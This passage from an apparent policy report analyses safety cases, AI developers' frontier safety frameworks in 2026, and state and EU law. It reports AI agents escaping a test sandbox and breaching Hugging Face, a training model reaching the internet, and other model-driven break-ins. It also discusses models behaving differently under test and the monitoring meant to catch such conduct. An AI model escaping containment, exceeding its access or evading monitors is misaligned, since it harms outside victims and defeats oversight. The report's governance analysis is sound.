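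The safety case can be judged without knowing how the fire started. The MOD team would have been wrong to classify H73 as tolerable even if XV230 had landed safely. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and the review identifies only probable causes. BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

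### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety", meaning documentation that satisfies a procedure without reducing or revealing risk. Such documentation can be worse than none, because people stop watching for a hazard when they believe somebody has dealt with it.

The review lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Some are in the writing, such as obscure language and a length meant to justify the consultants' invoices. The review also faults auditors for checking that the authors had followed the process but seldom asking whether the argument was any good. Lord Cullen had heard the same complaint while leading another inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which published its first report in 2001. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening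 on the ground.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but make them follow six principles. The table pairs each principle with a fault he found and a check that readers can make.

| The case should be | Fault in earlier cases | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct | Repetition and impenetrable detail | Whether the worst hazards are easy to find |
| Home-grown | Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft | Whether the people who run the system helped to write the case |
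| Accessible | Documents left on shelves or in databases that front-line staff could not easily use | Whether those staff have read it |
| Proportionate | Equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards | How much of the analysis deals with severe harm |
| Easy to understand | Obscure language | Whether a newcomer can restate the main argument |
| Document-lite | Paperwork as an end in itself | What the organisation repaired or decided as a result |

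His other recommendations for safety cases were:

- Rename them "risk cases", since their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.
- Have the regulator or the armed services write and maintain them, with a major role for front-line staff.
- Keep a single concise case for each type of aircraft throughout its life, backed by a single register of risks.
- Require only "reasonable confirmation" that risks are ALARP, in place of a compelling case that the system is safe.

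Haddon-Cave told the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. But the new name did not last, and MOD guidance still uses the term "safety case".

AI developers already write their own safety cases, which avoids the fault of handing the thinking to a contractor but doesn't guarantee a good case. They may still lack a skilled critic. Haddon-Cave cited the York engineer Tim Kelly, who observed that a safety case needs one person with the skill to build the argument and another with the skill to attack it, and that the second is often missing. Kelly also warned that a team may claim in a diagram box that it has acceptably mitigated every hazard, and refer the reader to a log where the position is less clear-cut. Anyone who followed such a reference in the Nimrod case would have found hazard H73 there.

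Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to read the Nimrod review. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) adds problems from its own experience, and several are easy to look for:

- The authors make an assumption without support early on and treat it as a fact later.
- Expert judgement, whenever the authors appeal to it, comes out in favour of the existing design.
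- A problem that the authors should have solved appears in a plan for future work, with no firm date.
- Managers approve each document separately and take it for granted that the whole case is sound.

ONR calls the general pattern a "good news culture" and advises inspectors to assume that a facility is unsafe until someone has proved it safe. Cullen wanted operators to carry the same burden of argument, but inspectors have to keep holding them to it even after reading hundreds of reassuring pages.

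### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubts that better writing and reading are enough. In her 2011 working paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argues that the task invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think so. The same engineer would ask different questions about the same data if she had to find out how the aircraft could crash. Greenblatt's objection to safety cases for AI is closely related. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a possible result of this bias, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to improve it.

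The bias could also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that a regulator who reads a safety case comes to think like its authors and stops acting as their adversary.

The Nimrod case supports her argument only in part. The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" looks like confirmation bias, and Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. But an adviser also signed off reports without reading them. That failure was not caused by a one-sided argument and could have happened with any kind of document.

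Defenders of safety cases replied on the same mailing list. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if the bias was so serious, it did not affect the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation, where certification works differently. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reported that assessors worked the same way under both systems, and that some companies presented the same case for the same equipment in each. This testimony is useful because it comes from someone who knows the assessors, but it cannot rule out bias in both systems. Another post in that discussion points out that a system can be acceptably safe even when the argument for it is badly flawed, but this does not help a regulator who has to decide in advance and has only the argument to go on.

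Practitioners have since accepted some of the criticism. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) concentrates on areas of weak practice and covers how to avoid bias.

Despite his criticism, Haddon-Cave considers safety cases "invaluable". He concluded that if the people who prepared the Nimrod case had worked with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and XV230 would not have been lost. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this as evidence that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively. But Nimrod shows the value of careful hazard analysis more clearly than the value of safety cases, because a proper search for hazards would have saved the aircraft whether or not anyone then arranged the results as an argument for safety.

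### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Leveson's second complaint is that there is little evidence that the method works, and its supporters largely concede this. Habli, who helped develop the BIG argument, also co-wrote *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, which asks what needs safety cases could meet, how they meet them, and which research methods could produce evidence of their effect. A field would normally have answered these questions before governments made the method compulsory.

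Accident statistics cannot quickly show whether safety cases work. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* finds that major disasters dominate the North Sea's death figures, so any comparison of the years before and after 1993, when the offshore regulations took effect, depends heavily on whether the years chosen include a disaster. If such disasters occurred at random, once in 25 years on average, the chance of 25 years without one would be about 37 per cent (e⁻¹) even if safety cases had achieved nothing. The paper calls the regulations a major step in the right direction but finds gaps in them, including difficulties with calculating risk.

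Opinion is more favourable. In a survey reported by Offshore Engineer, 76 per cent of respondents thought goal-setting regulation the most effective kind for improving safety. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, some people called for the United States to adopt something closer to the British system, and Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* starts from those calls. But people who work within a system are not neutral judges of it, and we can infer little from one American disaster about how many disasters a different system would have prevented.

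The evidence for the alternatives is not much better. Aviation regulators accept software partly because its makers have followed a detailed standard, but researchers have found little compelling evidence that such standards work. AI regulators therefore cannot choose between safety cases and prescriptive rules based on measured results. They have to judge which is more likely to uncover problems in a technology that changes every few months, which puts fixed rules at a disadvantage.

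### How far the method carries over to AI

HSE has studied extending safety cases to a new field, high-rise housing, and concluded that it was possible but would bring a number of challenges. Extending them to frontier AI is a bigger change, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that AI researchers have left out an important part of the method.

In older industries, engineers build the safety argument throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues surveyed the research on AI and found that authors mostly write about justifying a model's release once it exists. They compare this with aviation, where an airliner is safe to fly because its designers made careful decisions from the beginning, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A developer that argues only that its tests found nothing dangerous is offering the equivalent of those test flights, without evidence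 of careful design.

Under ONR's guidance, a nuclear plant's safety case is mostly a statement of intentions and principles at the design stage. The operator adds evidence and analysis as the project goes on, and should have a satisfactory case before it starts building the plant and again before it starts operating it. Even the first version has to address how the plant will eventually be dismantled.

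An early start leaves more remedies open. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual order of preference, which is to eliminate the hazard if possible, otherwise make it less likely or less severe, and then have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk. When Larkfield wrote its case for L3, the model already had its knowledge of biology, so the safety team could only add filters, account checks and monitoring. Before training, the team could also have removed some of the most dangerous material from the data. Feakins and colleagues doubt that a developer could remove all of it, given the amount of data, so Larkfield would still have needed the filters, but they would have had less to block.

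The criticism fits Anthropic's first sabotage report, which came out months after the model it covered. It fits OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines less well, because they call for documentation before a training run continues. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, saying this would break up a connected process. ONR, however, lets operators write separate cases as long as each takes account of the stages before and after it, which seems a sensible rule for AI as well.

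Their broader argument is that AI researchers, who justify safety cases partly by pointing to nuclear power and aviation, lose that justification if they adopt the name without the techniques. This is right, and the justification is weaker still because the evidence from those industries is thin.

Some of the techniques will be hard to borrow, however. Engineers know how often parts fail, so they can estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. If each of two shutdown valves fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts. If 5 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both valves, such as a maintenance error, the figure rises to about once in 20,000. AI developers have no comparable records for their safeguards, and each new model may change how well existing safeguards work. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect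 many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI.

The ALARP test has a similar difficulty. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite, and they suggest ALARP as a way round the problem. But ALARP compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes. If the harm counts as infinite, no precaution is ever disproportionate, so developers can't use the test to decide when to stop adding precautions, and somebody still has to set the maximum acceptable probability.

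A second difference is that nobody fully specifies what a frontier model will be able to do. Aircraft designers choose a top speed and then test whether the aircraft reaches it, whereas a developer discovers some of a model's abilities only after they emerge in training. An early safety case therefore cannot list every hazard, but it can state which abilities the developer expects, when the team will pause to test for others, and what result would make it stop the training run. This is close to the statement of intentions that ONR expects at the design stage.

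The hardest difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and act differently in it, whereas a valve works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to, and an AI developer may not know that its model is doing it. This weakens any safety case that rests on tests just before release and strengthens the argument for starting the case earlier. Records of what the developer rewarded during training, and of odd behaviour its staff noticed, do not depend on how the finished model behaves in tests.

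## Have developers done what their frameworks said?

A framework helps readers predict what a developer will do only to the extent that its wording rules some actions out. In January 2026, a reader of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could have predicted that the company would test its next model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and would add safeguards if the model reached the Critical threshold, but not how strong those safeguards would be, because the framework only required them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the standard for High models "super vague".

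### Scores for the documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They worked at SaferAI, which had rated frameworks before, and adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They published all 780 scores, one for each developer on each criterion, with their reasons, so readers can check any score they disagree with.

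Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. That is higher than any company's own score because no single company had the best commitment on every criterion.

The gap between the median and this combined score is widest for governance (20 against 75 per cent) and narrowest for risk analysis (17 against 39 per cent). Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps, including a pause in development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that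 such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to check afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, these scores measure the documents, not the companies' conduct. A company could raise its score just by rewriting its framework, and one that does more than it has promised gets no credit. A low score therefore means that the text is consistent with many kinds of conduct, good and bad.

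The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers more than documents. For the summer edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Only the four indicators in the "Safety Frameworks" domain concern the frameworks, and they match the four subjects that Stelling and colleagues used.

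| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for their frameworks without having published any. According to the institute, their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

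The other domains do cover conduct, but good grades there can also mislead. The institute placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran the broadest set of tests. The index covered evidence up to 3 June, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during one of those tests. The ranking partly reflected how broad the testing was, which doesn't show whether the tests were safe to run. One of the index's recommendations was more relevant to the break-in: OpenAI should evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company.

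### Text and conduct in 2026

The table below compares each of nine events with the most relevant framework clause in force at the time. An act is "required" if the clause called for it, "contrary" if it conflicted with the clause, "beyond" if the company did more than the clause asked, and "outside" if the clause did not cover it. The OpenAI clauses come from the 15 April 2025 version of its framework, and the Anthropic clauses from versions 2.2 and 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

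| Date (2026) | Event | Clause in force | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic removes its pledge to pause | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Outside: the pledge did not cover its own removal |
| July | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face during a test | Safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" | Outside, or contrary if the test counts as deployment |
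| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified a standard for safeguards | Required, at least in part |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and a longer hold on its largest run | "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" if they are not working as expected | Mostly beyond |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it will revise its framework, but first applies the old one to Astra | "we expect to further update" the framework before any model reaches Critical | Contrary, though only to an expectation |
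| Early September | OpenAI releases Astra with its advanced cyber features restricted | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Required |
| September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days | "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" | Beyond |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Required, if OpenAI found the safeguards insufficient |
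| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay of at least six weeks | Delay if it has a lead in automated research and "clear evidence" that no rival will soon catch up | Beyond |

Several of these classifications are debatable, and the reasons for them matter more than the totals.

### The pledge that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's original pledge to stop development depended on whether its model could cause catastrophic harm and whether its safeguards were adequate. Since version 3, adopted in February, the decision to stop has also depended on what competitors have released, so Anthropic could stop developing one model and continue with another that is equally dangerous. Predicting what Anthropic will do therefore requires knowing what its competitors have released.

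Anthropic broke no rule by removing the pledge, but anyone who had used it in January to predict what the company would do was wrong by the end of February. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and argued that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to restore its pledge.

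### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems in July. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models had planned and carried out the attack by themselves while OpenAI was testing them, Fortune (2026) reported.

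OpenAI's framework came close to covering this danger. Its section on cyber risk warns that models able to get past sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". For a model at the High level, however, it requires strong safeguards against misalignment only in "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model that summer, as High. If the agents ran on a model at that level, the requirement applied only if the test counted as deployment. OpenAI normally treats research and internal deployment as separate stages, and on that reading the requirement did not cover the test. A critic could reply that a model with tools and a route to the internet poses the same danger whatever the company calls the exercise.

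OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) confirms that the company had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its framework. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, the incident had shown the company that its safety assumptions were too weak.

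OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, it already had adequate protection but had not applied it to its own tests. Both findings come from OpenAI's own checks, which it ran when it already knew what to look for.

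### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates this conclusion to the night before. The company paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

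The framework required extra safeguards during the development of any model that had reached Critical or that OpenAI expected to reach it. It also required OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified standards for those safeguards. Read strictly, this meant that OpenAI had to stop all development once it found the model Critical, and could resume only after writing the standards down. But OpenAI could answer that it specified them on 7 August by announcing stricter controls, so no halt was needed.

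*Path to Astra*, published on 1 September when OpenAI formally classified the model as Critical, comes closest to setting a public standard. It says the safeguards must "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. But the clause only committed OpenAI to halt until it had specified a standard, which it could do quickly. OpenAI did not have to publish the standard or have anyone else approve it, so a critic could hardly prove a breach.

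OpenAI then judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It first offered the advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defensive work to follow. This fits the framework, which lists limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard.

The evidence varied in strength. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI had other safeguards behind the refusals. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. The published account does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, seeing no attempts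 would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3 per cent.

OpenAI's framework requires it to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, the score it must reach. *Path to Astra* contains results but no thresholds, so a reader can see that Astra was better protected than Sol but can't tell whether 91.5 per cent was a pass.

The framework was also out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update was made. The company therefore had no prepared standard when it needed one.

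### Pauses that the framework did not require

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. When safeguards are found not to be working as expected, its framework requires OpenAI only to check that information and review the safeguards. The pause therefore went beyond what the framework required for models below the Critical level, though for Astra the separate rule on Critical models gave OpenAI a reason to hold back until its safeguards were ready.

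The company also strengthened its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff cannot dismiss a top-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. This rule appeared in a blog post, but it is far more definite than anything in the framework about stopping.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. It restarted training on 1 October without internet access for the models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая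 за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's August rule called for a pause in the affected activity, so the company went further than its rule by stopping work on all its most capable models.

OpenAI halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reported that the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's framework required it to hold the model back if it found that the safeguards did not reduce the risk enough. In November, however, the company explained the decision by citing "our safety standards", which by then included much that was not in the framework.

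### The rules move out of the framework

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is a fuller guide to OpenAI's current practice than the April 2025 framework. It explains which protections the company relies on at each stage from research to release. During research, OpenAI cannot yet be confident of a model's behaviour, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Employees and customers could not use an isolated model for real work, so once they begin using it, the company depends more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

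The post also describes measures that close much of the gap the breach exposed. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It monitors all internal deployments where models use tools. A central system called Control Room can stop a research task within 35 seconds, and requests to the models are blocked if the system fails. The Insider reported that this block already covered frontier research and would soon extend to other work. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification.

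The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient, but according to the post, decisions at each stage only "may be reviewed" with the group. OpenAI may not have intended any change, but the post's wording would allow some decisions to be made without the group's review.

A reader who studied only the framework would miss the rules most likely to stop a training run today. Some of those rules are stricter and easier to check than the old ones. They are also easier to withdraw, because a company can stop following a practice described in a blog post without publishing a revision.

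### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them alongside proposals for legislation. Mathur reported that Anthropic had also raised its standards for protecting models against theft and for making them behave as intended, and had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

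Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. It will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new, more capable model to help develop the next one. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

Anthropic's delay went beyond what its policy required, and the company did not present it as a duty under that policy. The first part of the policy's condition for a delay may have been close to being met, since Anthropic had warned investors that future models might soon reach its threshold for accelerated research. The second part, "clear evidence" that no rival would soon have a similar model, was far from met. Amodei described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, which is hard to reconcile with such evidence.

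January will be a better test of whether Anthropic keeps its word, because Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by then. But Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied, so outsiders could tell that the promise was broken only if the company started training and admitted that the work was unfinished.

### Frameworks, incidents or pressure?

If the frameworks guided these decisions, we would expect a company to have acted soon after a finding about a threshold, and on the models that the finding concerned. If the company was responding to incidents instead, its actions should have come soon after something went wrong and covered every model that might fail in the same way.

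The pause in work on Astra fits the first pattern. OpenAI acted within a day of its finding on Astra, the model had no part in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI applied a definition of Critical written 16 months earlier. The two training pauses fit the second pattern. Each followed an incident, and OpenAI chose which models to pause based on their capability and access, whether or not they had reached a threshold. OpenAI gave both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for its August changes. The restrictions on Astra's release also have two plausible causes, since the framework required sufficient safeguards and, as Fortune pointed out, the breach had increased concern about misuse.

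The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate, because the pressure grew out of the same incidents. An article dated 10 August on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after a series of security failures. OpenAI could foresee new legislation when it announced its pauses. California sued the company only in November, so the lawsuit cannot explain the earlier decisions, although fear of one might.

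Pressure is a more convincing explanation for OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that politics forced OpenAI to make them, noting that the company linked them to an accord it had signed at the White House. thezvi writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. He is right that the company had no legal obligation, since the accord was voluntary, but a company facing a state lawsuit has reasons to keep a public promise it might otherwise neglect.

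Anthropic's delay fits neither pattern well. The company denied that an incident, or a credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and it did not cite a threshold. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down, partly because AI had advanced so rapidly since the summer. His judgement may be the best explanation, but he did not form it in isolation. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

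OpenAI's framework probably made the most difference to Astra. It gave the company a definition of the danger before there was a product to sell, and a group whose job was to apply that definition. Without the framework, OpenAI might well have released the model with fewer restrictions. The training pauses would probably have happened anyway, since no company could easily carry on as usual after its test had become an attack on somebody else. OpenAI probably would not have improved its monitoring as much without the breach, since the gap was still there after the framework had been in force for over a year.

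### Who supplied the evidence

Most of this record comes from the companies, because outsiders can observe a release but not a training run that fails to start. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the delay. The best support for Anthropic's account is its prospectus, which, according to the same post, had already told investors on 26 October that the company had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing shows that Anthropic decided on a delay at least a month before Amodei's essay made it news.

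The breach of Hugging Face is better established, because the victim noticed it independently. Other incidents took longer to become public. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, and KTVU reported that Google disclosed this only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. No court has tested that claim yet, but if the number is roughly right, the public has heard about only a small fraction of the incidents.

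The public record probably makes the companies look more cautious than they are, because a company has good reason to publicise a pause and little reason to announce that it considered one and carried on. The table includes only the nine events that became public, so the share of them that went beyond a framework is not a fair estimate of how often developers go beyond their frameworks. The outside assessors may fill some of the gaps in this record. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

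### Which clauses held

Developers adhered most closely to their definitions of thresholds. OpenAI did not rewrite its Critical cyber threshold when Astra approached it, although the classification meant restricting a valuable part of the product. The definition was fairly concrete, and the classification would have been hard to deny once OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI also announced its finding before release, in keeping with its promise to publish such results.

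OpenAI also followed its clauses that make release depend on safeguards, in the sense that it restricted one model and withheld another. Readers can expect a company with such clauses to do something before it releases a dangerous model, but they can infer little about how much it will do, because the company decides what is sufficient.

Promises to stop development were the least reliable. Anthropic removed its promise, and OpenAI's was loose enough to allow work on Astra to continue. This may be because a company that stops development loses ground to rivals, while a restricted release still brings in customers. Both companies later slowed their training for longer than their frameworks required, but a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

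OpenAI did not invoke its framework's clause about competitors when it explained Astra's release. The clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first announce the change and establish that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the rival. The announcement should let readers know when OpenAI relies on the clause. Readers have less evidence of when Anthropic's condition about competitors takes effect, because this can happen simply by the company continuing to train.

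A framework is therefore a fair guide to which dangers a developer will test for and which models will face restrictions on release, but a poor one to when training will stop or for how long. A reader in 2026 would have learned more about training pauses from the latest incident and what the company announced in the weeks after it.

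## What does the law let regulators do with these documents?

Before 2026, no American law required a frontier developer to follow its own safety framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required this since 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Officials can now punish a large developer for breaking its own rules, but none of the three laws lets them refuse to approve a model because the argument for its safety is weak. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to giving regulators that power.

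The state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that has such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

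| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later | 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers a year later |
| Main documents | Framework, a report with each new model, summaries of risk from internal use | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same as California, plus a yearly audit | Framework and model report, for companies that sign the code |
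| Who sees the unredacted version | Nobody named in the Act | Nobody named in the Act | The auditor | The EU's AI Office |
| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to it, and the Act separately requires them to reduce the risk |
| False statements covered | Materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless reasonable and in good faith | The same | The same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests |
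| Main powers | The attorney general can sue | The attorney general can sue, and a new office can make rules | The attorney general can sue | The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require safeguards or restrict its sale |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

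### What California's officials can see and punish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. Most of these documents existed already, so the main change is that developers can now be penalised for ignoring them.

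Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The Act gives no official a routine right to read that version, so the attorney general would probably have to open an investigation or sue to get it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Officials can learn a developer's conclusions from these summaries but may not be able to check the reasoning behind them.

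Employees may therefore be the attorney general's best source of information. The Act protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

The rule on false statements has an exception for statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose Larkfield announces that it monitors every conversation with L3, but an engineer has switched off monitoring for a fifth of them. An executive who believed the announcement but never checked it acted in good faith, though perhaps not reasonably, so the exception might not apply. If Larkfield instead predicted, after careful tests, that its filters would stop novices, and was wrong, the exception would probably apply. The rule is therefore more useful against false accounts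 of what a company does than against honest forecasts that turn out wrong.

Legislators softened the bill before they passed it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. The final Act also doesn't require audits, although an earlier version would have required them from 2030. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, that date would have given an AI auditing industry time to develop.

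Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state within 15 days. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. That exclusion may not apply to OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. But unless someone was hurt, OpenAI had to report the breach only if the agents had deceived the company and the deception showed that greater risk. A developer may therefore not have to report a serious escape, even though lawmakers wrote the rule partly to give early warning.

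### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the text matches California's. However, under California's law the framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The difference could matter if a company writes "we choose safeguards case by case", which arguably describes an approach but gives hardly any detail.

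The Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks and further information after an incident. Developers have to report critical incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. They also have to file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the office's costs. The Act doesn't let the office reject the statement on the grounds that the developer's safety argument is poor, so the filing requirement only partly resembles a licence.

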